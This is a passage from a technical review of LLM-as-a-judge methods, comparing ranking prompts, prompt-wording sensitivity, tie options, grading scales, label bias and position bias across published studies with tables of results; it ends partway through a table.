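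The select-the-top prompt's advantage is mostly in precision. With seven candidates on CoNLL-2014, it was 1.3 points ahead in precision and 0.2 ahead in recall. With seven on BEA-dev, it was 0.5 points ahead in precision and 0.5 behind in recall. Its advantage therefore depends partly on the extra weight that F0.5 gives to precision. Under the more common F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, the four gaps shrink from 1.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 points to about 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 and 0.6.

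The choice of score matters even more when comparing GPT-4 with other methods. On CoNLL-2014, GPT-4 with the select-the-top prompt is below majority voting on F0.5 but above it on F1, at 64.8 against 59.1. F0.5 is the standard score for this task, but the researchers found that automatic scores don't always correlate well with human ratings. GPT-4 may have been choosing corrections that many readers would like but that F0.5 penalizes.

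### Evidence from document search

Researchers have also compared similar prompts for ranking search passages. Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, compared setwise selection, which builds a ranking from repeated select-the-top prompts, with the pointwise, pairwise and listwise methods. Podolak and colleagues reran the comparison with open models. The table shows their results for the TREC 2019 queries as nDCG@10, the measure of ranking quality used for RankGPT, on a scale from 0 to 100:

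| Judge | Full-ranking prompt, sliding windows | Select-the-top prompt, same windows | Setwise selection with heapsort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 56.1 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 56.8 | 67.5 | 67.9 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 66.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 50.5 | not tested | 58.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 65.1 | not tested | 64.8 |

Setwise selection was clearly better for four of the five models. With Vicuna, the full-ranking prompt scored slightly higher, as it did on the 2020 queries (61.7 to 60.1). But the first and last columns also differ in which passages the judge compares and how often. Heapsort used about 130 calls per query, and the sliding windows used 245.

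The middle column is closer to a fair test because it uses the same windows and number of calls as the first column. The prompt asks only for the most relevant passage, and a program sorts the passages by the probability of each label. This raised the scores of the three Flan-T5 models by 10.4, 10.6 and 4.1 points. It was also faster because the judge didn't have to generate a list. With Flan-T5-large, a query took 13 seconds instead of 73.

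Even here, both the prompt and the way the program read the verdict changed. Sorting by probability always gives a complete ranking, while a written list can omit or repeat passages. Part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding faulty lists, which would fit the smaller improvement for the largest model. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026), a more recent study of search ranking, also ties the prompt to the ranking method, always asking for only the most relevant passage when it ranks by label probabilities.

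Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, come closer to testing the effect of the request alone. They put all 100 passages for a query in one prompt. One version asks for the most relevant passage, and the other asks for both the most and the least relevant. A program puts each chosen passage in the next open place at the top or bottom of the final ranking, then sends the rest again until every passage is ranked. The second version needs 50 calls instead of 98.

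The extra request lowered nDCG@10 most for the smallest models. For Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, the score fell from 50.3 to 40.1, and with 2 billion, from 54.9 to 50.2. With 27 billion parameters it was 71.9 either way, and for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 it rose slightly, from 71.3 to 71.6.

Part of such a difference could arise because the second version also removes the passage judged worst, which might be a good one. The researchers therefore tried a variant on three mid-sized models in which the judge still named the worst passage but the program put it back, leaving the additional request as the main difference. Asking only for the best still did better with Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but worse with Ministral 3 8B. The results suggest that the harm from asking for more depends on the model and may be negligible for strong ones, although asking for a second label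 demands much less than asking for a full ranking, and the largest model tested is small by the standards of late 2026.

Li, Yu and colleagues also compared the 50-call method with a single prompt that asks for all 100 passages in order. Averaged over the same three models, the 50-call method scored 68.7 and the single prompt 66.8. The test covered only 43 queries, and the researchers don't report whether the gap is statistically significant. The 50-call method also used 27 times as many tokens. The increase would be smaller for seven candidates, because naming the best and worst each time ranks them all in three calls.

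In this study, the researchers also varied the number of passages from which the judge picked the best. nDCG@10 was 69.0 with three passages at a time and 68.9 with 20, and it dropped sharply only at 50 and 100. Seven options are evidently not too many in themselves, even for models of eight or nine billion parameters. But passages from a search usually differ much more than seven corrections of one sentence, so the similarity of the corrections could still have been a problem for GPT-4.

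### Does it help to compare pairs before ranking?

If ranking seven candidates at once is too difficult, it might help to have the judge work up to it in steps. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with GPT-4o. One prompt asked for a verdict on every pair of responses and then for a full ranking based on those verdicts, all in one reply. For seven responses, this meant 21 verdicts before the ranking. The other prompt asked for the ranking directly. The researchers then checked how often the ranking placed the better response of a pair higher:

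| Data set | Ranking after pairwise verdicts | Direct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar, seven responses per question | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| RM-Bench, six responses per question | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| MT-Bench, six responses per question | 83.7% | 86.8% |

The direct ranking was more accurate on all three data sets. The Nectar figures are the weakest evidence because their reference labels came from GPT-4o's own pairwise verdicts. The MT-Bench labels are unanimous human preferences. Wang and colleagues think the intermediate verdicts do the same harm as written reasoning, which in their other experiments often made the judge settle on an answer too early and lose information about close calls. The intermediate verdicts, at 80.4%, 62.1% and 80.8%, were also less accurate than the direct ranking, so they were a poor basis for the final ranking.

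The direct ranking also had the strongest position bias. The researchers measured this bias as the correlation between how far apart two responses were in the prompt and the judge's preference between them. The correlation was 0.06 to 0.12 for the direct ranking and 0.04 to 0.10 for the ranking after pairwise verdicts. GPT-4o tended to favor earlier responses. Choosing a prompt only for its low position bias would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate ranking.

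Both prompts ask for a full ranking, so this doesn't test prompts that ask only for the best output. It does show that a full ranking can be accurate. On MT-Bench, the direct ranking was about as accurate as GPT-4o's separate pairwise verdicts (84.7% to 87.3%, depending on the method) and slightly more accurate than separate scores (at most 85.1%). It needs one call, while comparing every pair in both orders needs 30.

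### Measuring the winner or the whole ranking

Whether a judge has to pick a winner or rank all the outputs also affects how to evaluate it, because a format can do well on one task and badly on the other. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 15,406 responses to 4,000 questions in five ways: accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a comparison with one fixed response, and a pairwise tournament. For each question they kept the top response as training data, breaking ties at random. They used existing GPT-4 scores as the reference, not human ratings.

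With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, accept-or-reject verdicts agreed best with the reference on tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties. But they were the worst of the five at choosing the top response. They matched the reference on 50.5% of questions, compared with 60.7% for scores from 0 to 100 and an expected 35.7% for random choice.

For example, suppose the true order of three responses is A, B, C, and the judge accepts A and B but rejects C. This correctly places A and B above C but leaves them tied. Tau-b discounts the tie and comes to 0.82, which looks good, but a program that has to choose one response and breaks the tie at random picks A only half the time. In the experiment, accept-or-reject verdicts left a tie for first place on 77–78% of questions, so most of the choices were random.

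Differences like these don't always affect the end result. Gondara and colleagues trained models on the responses DeepSeek chose under each format, and no format was reliably better than another, even though DeepSeek had mostly chosen different responses under each. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences. Nearly all the training sets DeepSeek chose did better than random sets of the same size in at least some comparisons.

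None of the five formats was a select-the-top or full-ranking prompt, and no published test from 2026 appears to give a current judge the same candidates and change only whether it names the winner or ranks them all. Such a test would need several wordings of each prompt, the same candidate orders for both, and some repeated runs with nothing changed. For now, a user who needs only a winner has a weak reason to ask only for that. A user who needs the full order can try both prompts on a sample of questions to see how often the winners differ.

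## How much do other changes to the prompt's wording alter the verdict?

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording a prompt while asking for the same decision changes few verdicts when the judge picks one of two answers. When the judge scores a text from 1 to 5, rewording changes nearly one in five verdicts, even after subtracting the changes that happen by chance. More specific choices, such as how to label the candidates, can have larger or smaller effects depending on the judge.

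### The JudgeSense benchmark

JudgeSense has 880 items from existing data sets with human labels, divided into four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is correct (250 items), scores a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 (250), picks the passage that better answers a query about COVID-19 (250), or picks the better of two chatbot responses (130). Each item comes with two instructions that should mean the same thing. One pair for the first task is:

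- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The statement and the allowed answers stay the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges this way, all but one at temperature 0.

An earlier version of the benchmark was withdrawn, so its results should not be used. It had only 75 items, and the correct candidate always came first in the pairwise tasks, so a judge that always answered "A" got a perfect score on them. One instruction also asked whether a text contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other instructions, and a judge that understood both kinds of question looked inconsistent. The current version shows every pair in both orders and has no reversed questions.

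The researchers sent each prompt twice to measure how often scores changed without any rewording. GLM-5.2 gave 38% of the summaries a different coherence score after the rewording, but it also changed 33% of its scores when the prompt stayed the same, so only 5 percentage points can be attributed to the wording. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 20.8% and 0.2%, so nearly all of its changes came from the wording.

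### Results by task

The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed because of the wording, after subtracting repeat noise. It includes only judges that agreed with themselves on at least 90% of repeated prompts:

| Task | Allowed answers | Judges | Changed by rewording (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 | 11.4 to 24.8 |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 | 2.9 to 8.5 |
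| Preference | A or B | 20 | 4.5 | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 3.4 | 1.0 to 5.8 |

The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors, which group the judges by the company that trained them. Models from one company share training data and methods, so three Qwen models provide less evidence than three unrelated models. Resampling the source texts while keeping the judges fixed gives a much narrower interval for coherence, from 16.7 to 19.1 points, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of judges.

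Bellibatlu and colleagues consider an effect below 2 points too small to matter in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. All four effects are significantly above 2 points if every judge counts as independent evidence. When judges are grouped by company and the results are corrected for testing four tasks, only the effects for coherence and factuality are. The effect for preference falls just short of significance, and the effect for relevance falls well short.

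All four effects are still significantly above zero, but this means little. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that a judge gives answer $k$ under the two wordings. Two runs of the first prompt agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs of the second with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. The expected loss of agreement is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) - \sum_k p_k q_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

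This is above zero whenever the wording changes the probabilities at all, however slightly, so only the size of the effect is informative.

The effect of rewording on coherence scores varied greatly between judges. It was 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 18.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 33.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the scores that changed moved by a single grade. Gemini 3.7 Flash was much steadier than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash (29.8 points), but Llama 4 Scout (33.0 points) was about as unsteady as the older Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were not consistently steadier. The study includes no OpenAI model.

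The interpretation of these results also depends on whether the paired instructions mean the same thing. Nobody independently rated the 40 pairs for equivalence for this version. If a judge applies a stricter standard to "factually correct" than to "accurate", some of the measured effect comes from a change in meaning.

### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording

After the rewording, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence score to 62.8% of summaries, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 66.8%. When the prompt was repeated unchanged, DeepSeek gave the same score only 63.0% of the time, while Llama always did. Subtracting each model's rate after rewording from its rate on repeated prompts gives a wording effect of 0.2 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33.2 for Llama. This does not make DeepSeek the better judge, because its scores vary so much by chance that the test cannot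 detect most of the effect of the wording.

The formula for excess flips also applies here. If rewording alone would reverse 20% of two-way verdicts, the excess is 20 points for a judge without noise, 16 for one with 10% repeat noise, and 10 for one with 25%. Bellibatlu and colleagues limit repeat noise to 10%, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. Within that limit, subtracting repeat noise understates the effect on two-way verdicts by at most a fifth.

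The same model can look less sensitive to wording because it runs in a noisier setting. The researchers also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside agent software, which sent the items in batches of 50 and did not let them set the temperature. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%, but its agreement on repeated prompts fell further, from 99.8% to 68.4%. Its measured sensitivity to wording, which is the difference between the two rates, therefore dropped from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though its scores had become less reliable.

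### A second prompt template

Yagubyan tested prompt wording on 10 questions, each with two answers of similar quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared every pair of answers 20 times with a standard prompt and 20 times with a second template. The majority winner changed on two of the 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

The 25% is a rough estimate. Its 95% interval would run from about 11% to 47% even if the 20 cases were independent, and they are not fully independent because both judges were tested on the same questions. Some of the changes could also be due to chance, because two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt can produce different majorities when a judge's verdicts split almost evenly. There was no second set with the same prompt for comparison. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the phrasing.

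The rate is still plausibly higher than the 4.5 points on JudgeSense's preference task, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. JudgeSense uses only pairs on which a clear majority of people preferred one response, and a small change in wording is less likely to reverse a clear preference.

The layout of a prompt can change the verdict even if the text stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues gave their typed decision models the same judging material either as one block or in separate fields for the question and each response. Kev 4B repeated all its verdicts on identical prompts but changed 6.9% of them when the layout changed. Jev, another of these models, changed only 0.8%.

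### Is prompt sensitivity caused by rigid answer matching?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. A program that looks for an exact phrase or compares the probabilities of answer letters can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. If one prompt leads to more answers in an unexpected form, the model's score drops even though its answers are just as good.

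In one study, seven models answered questions from six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when a program scored the answers by comparing letter probabilities. The standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5 when Gemini 2.0 Flash instead judged whether the answers matched the correct ones. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of four models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, scores from a program that recognized equivalent expressions were about as stable as the LLM judge's.

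Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this experiment compares ways of scoring a model, while theirs tests the judge that does the scoring. Hua and colleagues varied the prompts for the models being tested, not the judge's instructions. Their judge also had the correct answer for comparison, which made its task easier than rating coherence. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

Stable averages can also hide changes on individual questions. When people checked a sample of the answers from Hua and colleagues' experiment, the 12 templates had produced either all right or all wrong answers on 73% of questions. On the other 27%, the result varied with the template, but the changes largely cancelled out. A judge's average scores for two systems can likewise stay stable while its choice between two particular answers changes with the prompt.

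Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement, so their strict reading of answers could inflate their estimate, although they say it cannot. On the relevance task, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unreadable under one wording and 12% under the other, and the researchers exclude this result from their main comparison. The coherence result doesn't have this problem, since no judge had more than 0.8% unreadable replies on that task. The much smaller effect on relevance is less certain, because some of the judges included there had rates of 8% or 9%.

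### Asking for an explanation first

Many judging prompts ask for a short explanation before the verdict. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with and without this request on RewardBench and on MT-bench pairs for which the human raters were unanimous. The table shows how often the written verdicts or scores identified the better response, with half credit for ties:

| Judge and method | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | MT-bench, with explanation | MT-bench, without |
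|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pairwise | 88.4% | 89.7% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o, pointwise | 85.1% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise | 68.9% | 58.9% | 76.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise | 69.6% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 71.9% |

Removing the explanation made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, but it lowered the accuracy of Llama's pairwise verdicts by 10 to 13 points, so at least a tenth of those verdicts must have changed. The share that changed could be much higher for both judges, because verdicts that became correct offset those that became wrong.

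Asking for an explanation can lower accuracy when a program reads the judge's probabilities, because written reasoning tends to concentrate them on one answer. On RewardBench, Llama's pointwise accuracy with probability-weighted scores was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Wang and colleagues also found that explanations made severe position bias more common.

The study tried only one explanation prompt for each method, and its models are from 2023 and 2024. Leaving out the request for an explanation no longer guarantees an immediate verdict, since some newer models always reason before they answer. Two of the seven LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested cannot run without hidden reasoning.

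### Allowing ties

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) includes a tie option because two solutions to a problem may both be right or both be wrong, and forcing a choice between them would add noise to the tournament.

When allowed to declare a tie, GPT-5 did so on only 3.9% of 7,000 pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). When it scored the same responses separately from 0 to 100, 3,662 pairs had equal scores although the reference preferred one response. In direct comparisons, it chose a winner for 97.9% of those pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Its direct verdicts therefore captured differences in quality that its scores missed, and equal scores were weak evidence that two responses were equally good.

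Smaller judges can be less accurate when they have more verdicts to choose from. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a verdict without an explanation, its accuracy on MT-bench was 76.5% with two options, 70.8% with an added tie option, and 64.8% with five options, which also let the judge say that one response was much better. With an explanation, accuracy fell less, from 80.0% with two options to 78.1% with three and 77.1% with five. But this test favors the two-option prompt, because people preferred one response in every pair, so a tie was never correct.

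Whether ties are useful depends on the candidates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers have the same content and differ only in presentation, but as a loss of information when one answer is moderately better. A researcher can test how a judge uses the tie option by including some identical pairs and some with a known difference. A high rate of ties on both would mean that the judge overuses ties.

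### The number of grades

A scale with more grades can separate candidates more finely, but it also gives the wording more ways to change a score. To test how much this contributes to the large effect on coherence, Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced each score to high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3) and repeated the calculation. The effect fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, only about a third larger than the effect on factuality. Most of the difference between the two tasks therefore comes from the number of grades on the scale. A different dividing line would give a different figure, and the coarser scale hides changes within each half, such as a move from 4 to 5, without making the judge steadier.

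*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks, with fractions allowed on every scale. Overall, the models agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied by benchmark. Each model's scores were consistent across scales for tasks with fairly clear answers, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less so for rating summaries and chatbot responses. Some of that inconsistency must be chance, because the models ran at temperature 1.

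These results are only partly relevant to ranking, because Li and colleagues measured whether models gave the same scores as people. A judge that scores every candidate one point too high would do badly on that measure but still rank them correctly.

For ranking, a finer scale helps only if the judge uses it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 used about 20 different values on the 0–100 scale. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of grades from 9 to 99, the share of RewardBench pairs with tied written scores fell from 35% to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 84.0% to 81.7%, and Llama's barely changed. On MT-bench, Llama's accuracy rose by 3.2 points and GPT-4o's fell by 2.1. No single number of grades was best in these studies, but expanding a scale from 9 to 99 grades is an unreliable way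 to break ties.

### Candidate labels

A label saying where a text supposedly came from can change the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) isolated this effect by showing judges two summaries from the same language model, one labeled as the work of an LLM and the other as the output of traditional machine learning. In five open-weight models, the labels shifted between 29% and 51% of the verdict probability toward the favored label. With one of the prompts that asked the judge to reason, the shift was larger for every model and reached 71% for Mistral.

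Claims about authorship also affect the scores judges give when they rate outputs one at a time. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), most judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another model's, regardless of who had produced it. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested 90 texts under different filenames, scoring each text 12 times under each filename. The judges slightly preferred texts attributed to people over those attributed to LLMs, and often gave the lowest scores when the filename was uninformative. The effect varied from text to text, often by more than the average difference between labels.

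Lukassen and colleagues found a smaller effect in recent LLM judges. They replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, giving the worse response the name of a stronger model. The names clearly biased three of the eight typed decision models but none of the five LLM judges from 2026. However, the prompt told the judges to ignore the names, and the responses being compared differed in quality, unlike the two summaries from the same model. These differences could explain the smaller effect, so labels may still bias judges when candidates are close in quality.

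Neutral labels avoid the problem. When the candidates are files, this means removing model and author names from the filenames as well as from the prompt text.

### The order of score options in a rubric

Scoring candidates separately prevents any of them from gaining an advantage from its position, but the prompt can still contain a rubric whose order matters. The rubric lists what each score means, for example in five lines from "Score 1" to "Score 5". Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question and may prefer an option because of its place in the list.

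To separate this preference from the scores themselves, they used ten orders for each five-point rubric. Five are rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and five are rotations of the reverse order. Each score appears twice in each place, so a judge with no preference for any place would choose each place 20% of the time.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five options rather than two or nine, although GPT-OSS-20B's bias was as weak with two options as with three.

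The researchers then ranked four candidates per prompt by their average scores. One ranking used all ten orders, and the other used the usual order from 1 to 5 ten times. The table shows how often the top candidate differed:

| Judge | MT-bench | Vicuna-Bench | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.0% | 28.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 16.2% | 38.0% |
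| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.8% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.8% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 25.0% | 33.2% |

Ties probably explain part of this. At temperature 0, repeating the same prompt ten times usually gives the same whole number, so several of the four candidates can share the top score. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that separate them. This would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B's top choice changed so often even though it had almost no overall preference for any position. The figures therefore show how much the choice of procedure affects which candidate wins, but they don't measure bias alone.

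Using several orders brought the scores significantly closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set, and using three orders gave 70% of the improvement that using ten did.

The order of the criteria also matters. When a single prompt asked for scores on four or six criteria, such as coherence and relevance, moving a criterion to a different place in the list significantly changed its scores in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference in average score was 0.80 on a five-point scale. All candidates should therefore be scored with the criteria in the same order, or with the same set of random orders.

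### Telling the judge to ignore order

In their October 2026 study, Lukassen and colleagues used every prompt to instruct the judge not to let the order of the candidates influence its verdict. All eight typed decision models still showed position bias. Jev had excess flips of 8 percentage points and Tev1 had 24. The five LLM judges from 2026 had at most 6 points, but the two from 2024 had 37 and 21 with the same instruction. The improvement among LLM judges must therefore have come from the models, not from the instruction alone. Because every prompt included the instruction, the study cannot show whether it helped.

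Xu and colleagues tested the effect of telling the judge to ignore order, though for the order of score options rather than candidates. The instruction reduced their measure of bias by only 1%, while asking the judge to check the options step by step reduced it by 8%. Describing the scores in continuous text instead of a list increased the bias by 21%. Adding worked examples as reference points for the two ends of the scale reduced it most, by 34%, but the prompt is then no longer zero-shot.

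## How often does swapping two candidates change the verdict?

On ordinary pairs of answers, swapping the candidates changes roughly 4% to 20% of the verdicts of judges released in 2026, and much of that is chance. For judges from 2023 and 2024, it often changed a quarter or more. Rates measured on one kind of material don't hold for another. Swapping changed 12% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on chatbot answers in one study and 91% of its verdicts on news summaries in another.

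### Measurements from 2023 to 2025

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, then showed each pair of similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the changes favored whichever answer came first. GPT-4, for example, chose whichever came first on 30% of pairs and whichever came second on 5%.

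Peiyi Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score pairs of answers to 80 questions, with both answers in one prompt. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's result on 46% of questions when they came from ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna-13B, but on only 5% when they came from Vicuna-13B and the much weaker Alpaca-13B. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 82.5% and 52.5%. The rate therefore depended as much on which models were compared as on the judge.

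Shi and colleagues extended the test to 15 judges and over 150,000 verdicts in a study whose final version was published in December 2025. On MT-bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of one fixed model, Vicuna-13B, and flip rates ranged from 18% to 43%. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, each judge compared the work of ten models with a human's, and flip rates ranged from 11% to 77%, excluding one judge that almost never gave a usable reply.

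The study also allows a rough correction for chance. Shi and colleagues sent a sample of the prompts three times and report $R$, the average share of runs that gave the most common verdict. If one run of three disagrees, that share is two thirds, and two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree. Repeat noise is therefore $2(1-R)$ when there are two possible verdicts, and at most that when there are more. The table applies this to six of the judges:

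| Judge | Flip rate, MT-bench | Repeat noise | Excess flips (points) | Flip rate, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 6% | 12 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 8% | 10 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 0% | 24 | 20% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 20% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 8% | 22 | 24% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | 22% | 21 | 77% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. The correction supports this for most of these judges, but not for o1-mini. It has the same flip rate as GPT-4o, but nearly all of its changes could be due to chance. The estimates are rough because the repeated sample was small and the published values of $R$ have only two decimal places. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the MT-bench prompt allowed ties.

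Both the direction and the size of the bias varied. GPT-4 slightly favored the second slot on MT-bench and the first on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku favored the second slot on both, mildly on MT-bench and very strongly on DevBench.

### Old and new judges on the same pairs

Comparing flip rates across studies can't show whether judges have improved, because the pairs and prompts differ. Lukassen and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by giving two older and five new LLM judges the same 439 pairs. The pairs come from five public preference-training data sets and cover topics from code to role play. Each pair has a preferred and a rejected response, and the preferred one came first in half of the original prompts. The judges had to write a short explanation and then choose A or B, and they could not declare a tie.

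In the table, accuracy is the share of original prompts on which the judge chose the preferred response:

| Judge | Accuracy | Flip rate | Repeat noise | Excess flips in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 41% | 4% | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 65% | 26% | 5% | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 9) |
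| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76% | 5% | 2% | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 7% | 4% | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 4% | 3% | 1 (−1 to 3) |

The drop from 21 or more points to 6 or fewer is the best evidence that judges have become less sensitive to order. The older judges compared the same pairs, so easy pairs can't explain the drop.

Lukassen and colleagues write that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges. This is a fair description of Gemini 3.8 Flash but a little strong for the group, because the excess is significantly above zero for the other four. They count an effect as a bias only if its whole interval lies above 5 points, and none of the five judges meets that standard. But the intervals for Qwen, Haiku and Sonnet extend past 5, so the test doesn't rule out a bias above 5 points in those three.

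The raw flip rate still matters to anyone who runs each comparison once. Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B gave a different verdict on about one pair in seven after the swap. More than half of those changes would probably have happened without the swap, but the verdicts are unreliable whatever the cause.

The response in the first slot won about 70% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, 61% with GPT-4o and 53–54% with Qwen3.8-27B. We calculated these shares from the study's figures for how much less often a response won after moving to the second slot. With Haiku 5.5, the share is almost exactly 50%, although Haiku has as many excess flips as Qwen, because its order effects favor the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

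### Twenty-one judges on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues tested more judges than anyone else, 21 models from nine providers, in March and April 2026. They measured position bias mainly as the distance between the first-slot share and one half, using 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons in both orders, with ties allowed. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from April 2025.

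Newer models did not always do better on this measure. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had a distance of 0.083, while GPT-4o had 0.045. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three models built to reason would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. However, the researchers switched off or limited hidden reasoning wherever they could, so this result is weak evidence of how such models judge when they can reason freely.

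These distances are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how it counts ties. Suppose a judge with no preference for either slot declares a tie in 20% of its verdicts, so each slot wins 40%. If the ties stay in the total, the first-slot share is 0.10 away from one half, so an unbiased judge looks biased.

The flip rates, which Norman and colleagues measured for 17 of the judges, allow a check. If a tie counts as half a win for each slot, the distance can't be larger than half the flip rate. Nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit. GPT-5.4, for example, flipped on 11.4% of MT-Bench pairs, so its distance should be at most 0.057. The other two ways of counting ties don't fit Qwen 3 8B well:

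- If the calculation leaves ties out, Qwen must have declared a tie in more than half of its verdicts.
- If ties stay in the total, it must have done so in at least 20%, and in 38% if it had no overall preference for a slot.

Qwen agreed with people on 81% of the pairs that people had not called a tie, so it called at most 19% of those pairs a tie. Ties could explain Qwen's figure only if it declared many more ties on the remaining pairs.

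A simpler explanation is that the published numbers are the difference between the two slots' shares, which is twice the distance of the first slot's share from one half. The upper limit on these numbers would then be the flip rate. Thirteen of the 17 judges stay within that limit, and the other four exceed it by at most 0.006, which separate runs could easily cause. This explanation is inferred from the tables and contradicts the paper's definition. If it is right, the first slot's share is about 4 points from one half for GPT-5.4 and about 10 for Qwen 3 8B, and ties are not needed to explain the numbers.

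### Correcting these flip rates for chance

The flip rates themselves don't have this problem. For the newest models, Norman and colleagues judged every pair three times and report how often a run agreed with the majority, so the formula $2(1-R)$ applies again. The table shows the eight judges released in 2026. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one response is objectively better, in subjects such as mathematics and coding:

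| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Repeat noise | Excess flips (points) | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeat noise | Excess flips (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.3 | 2.0% | 2.2% | −0.2 |
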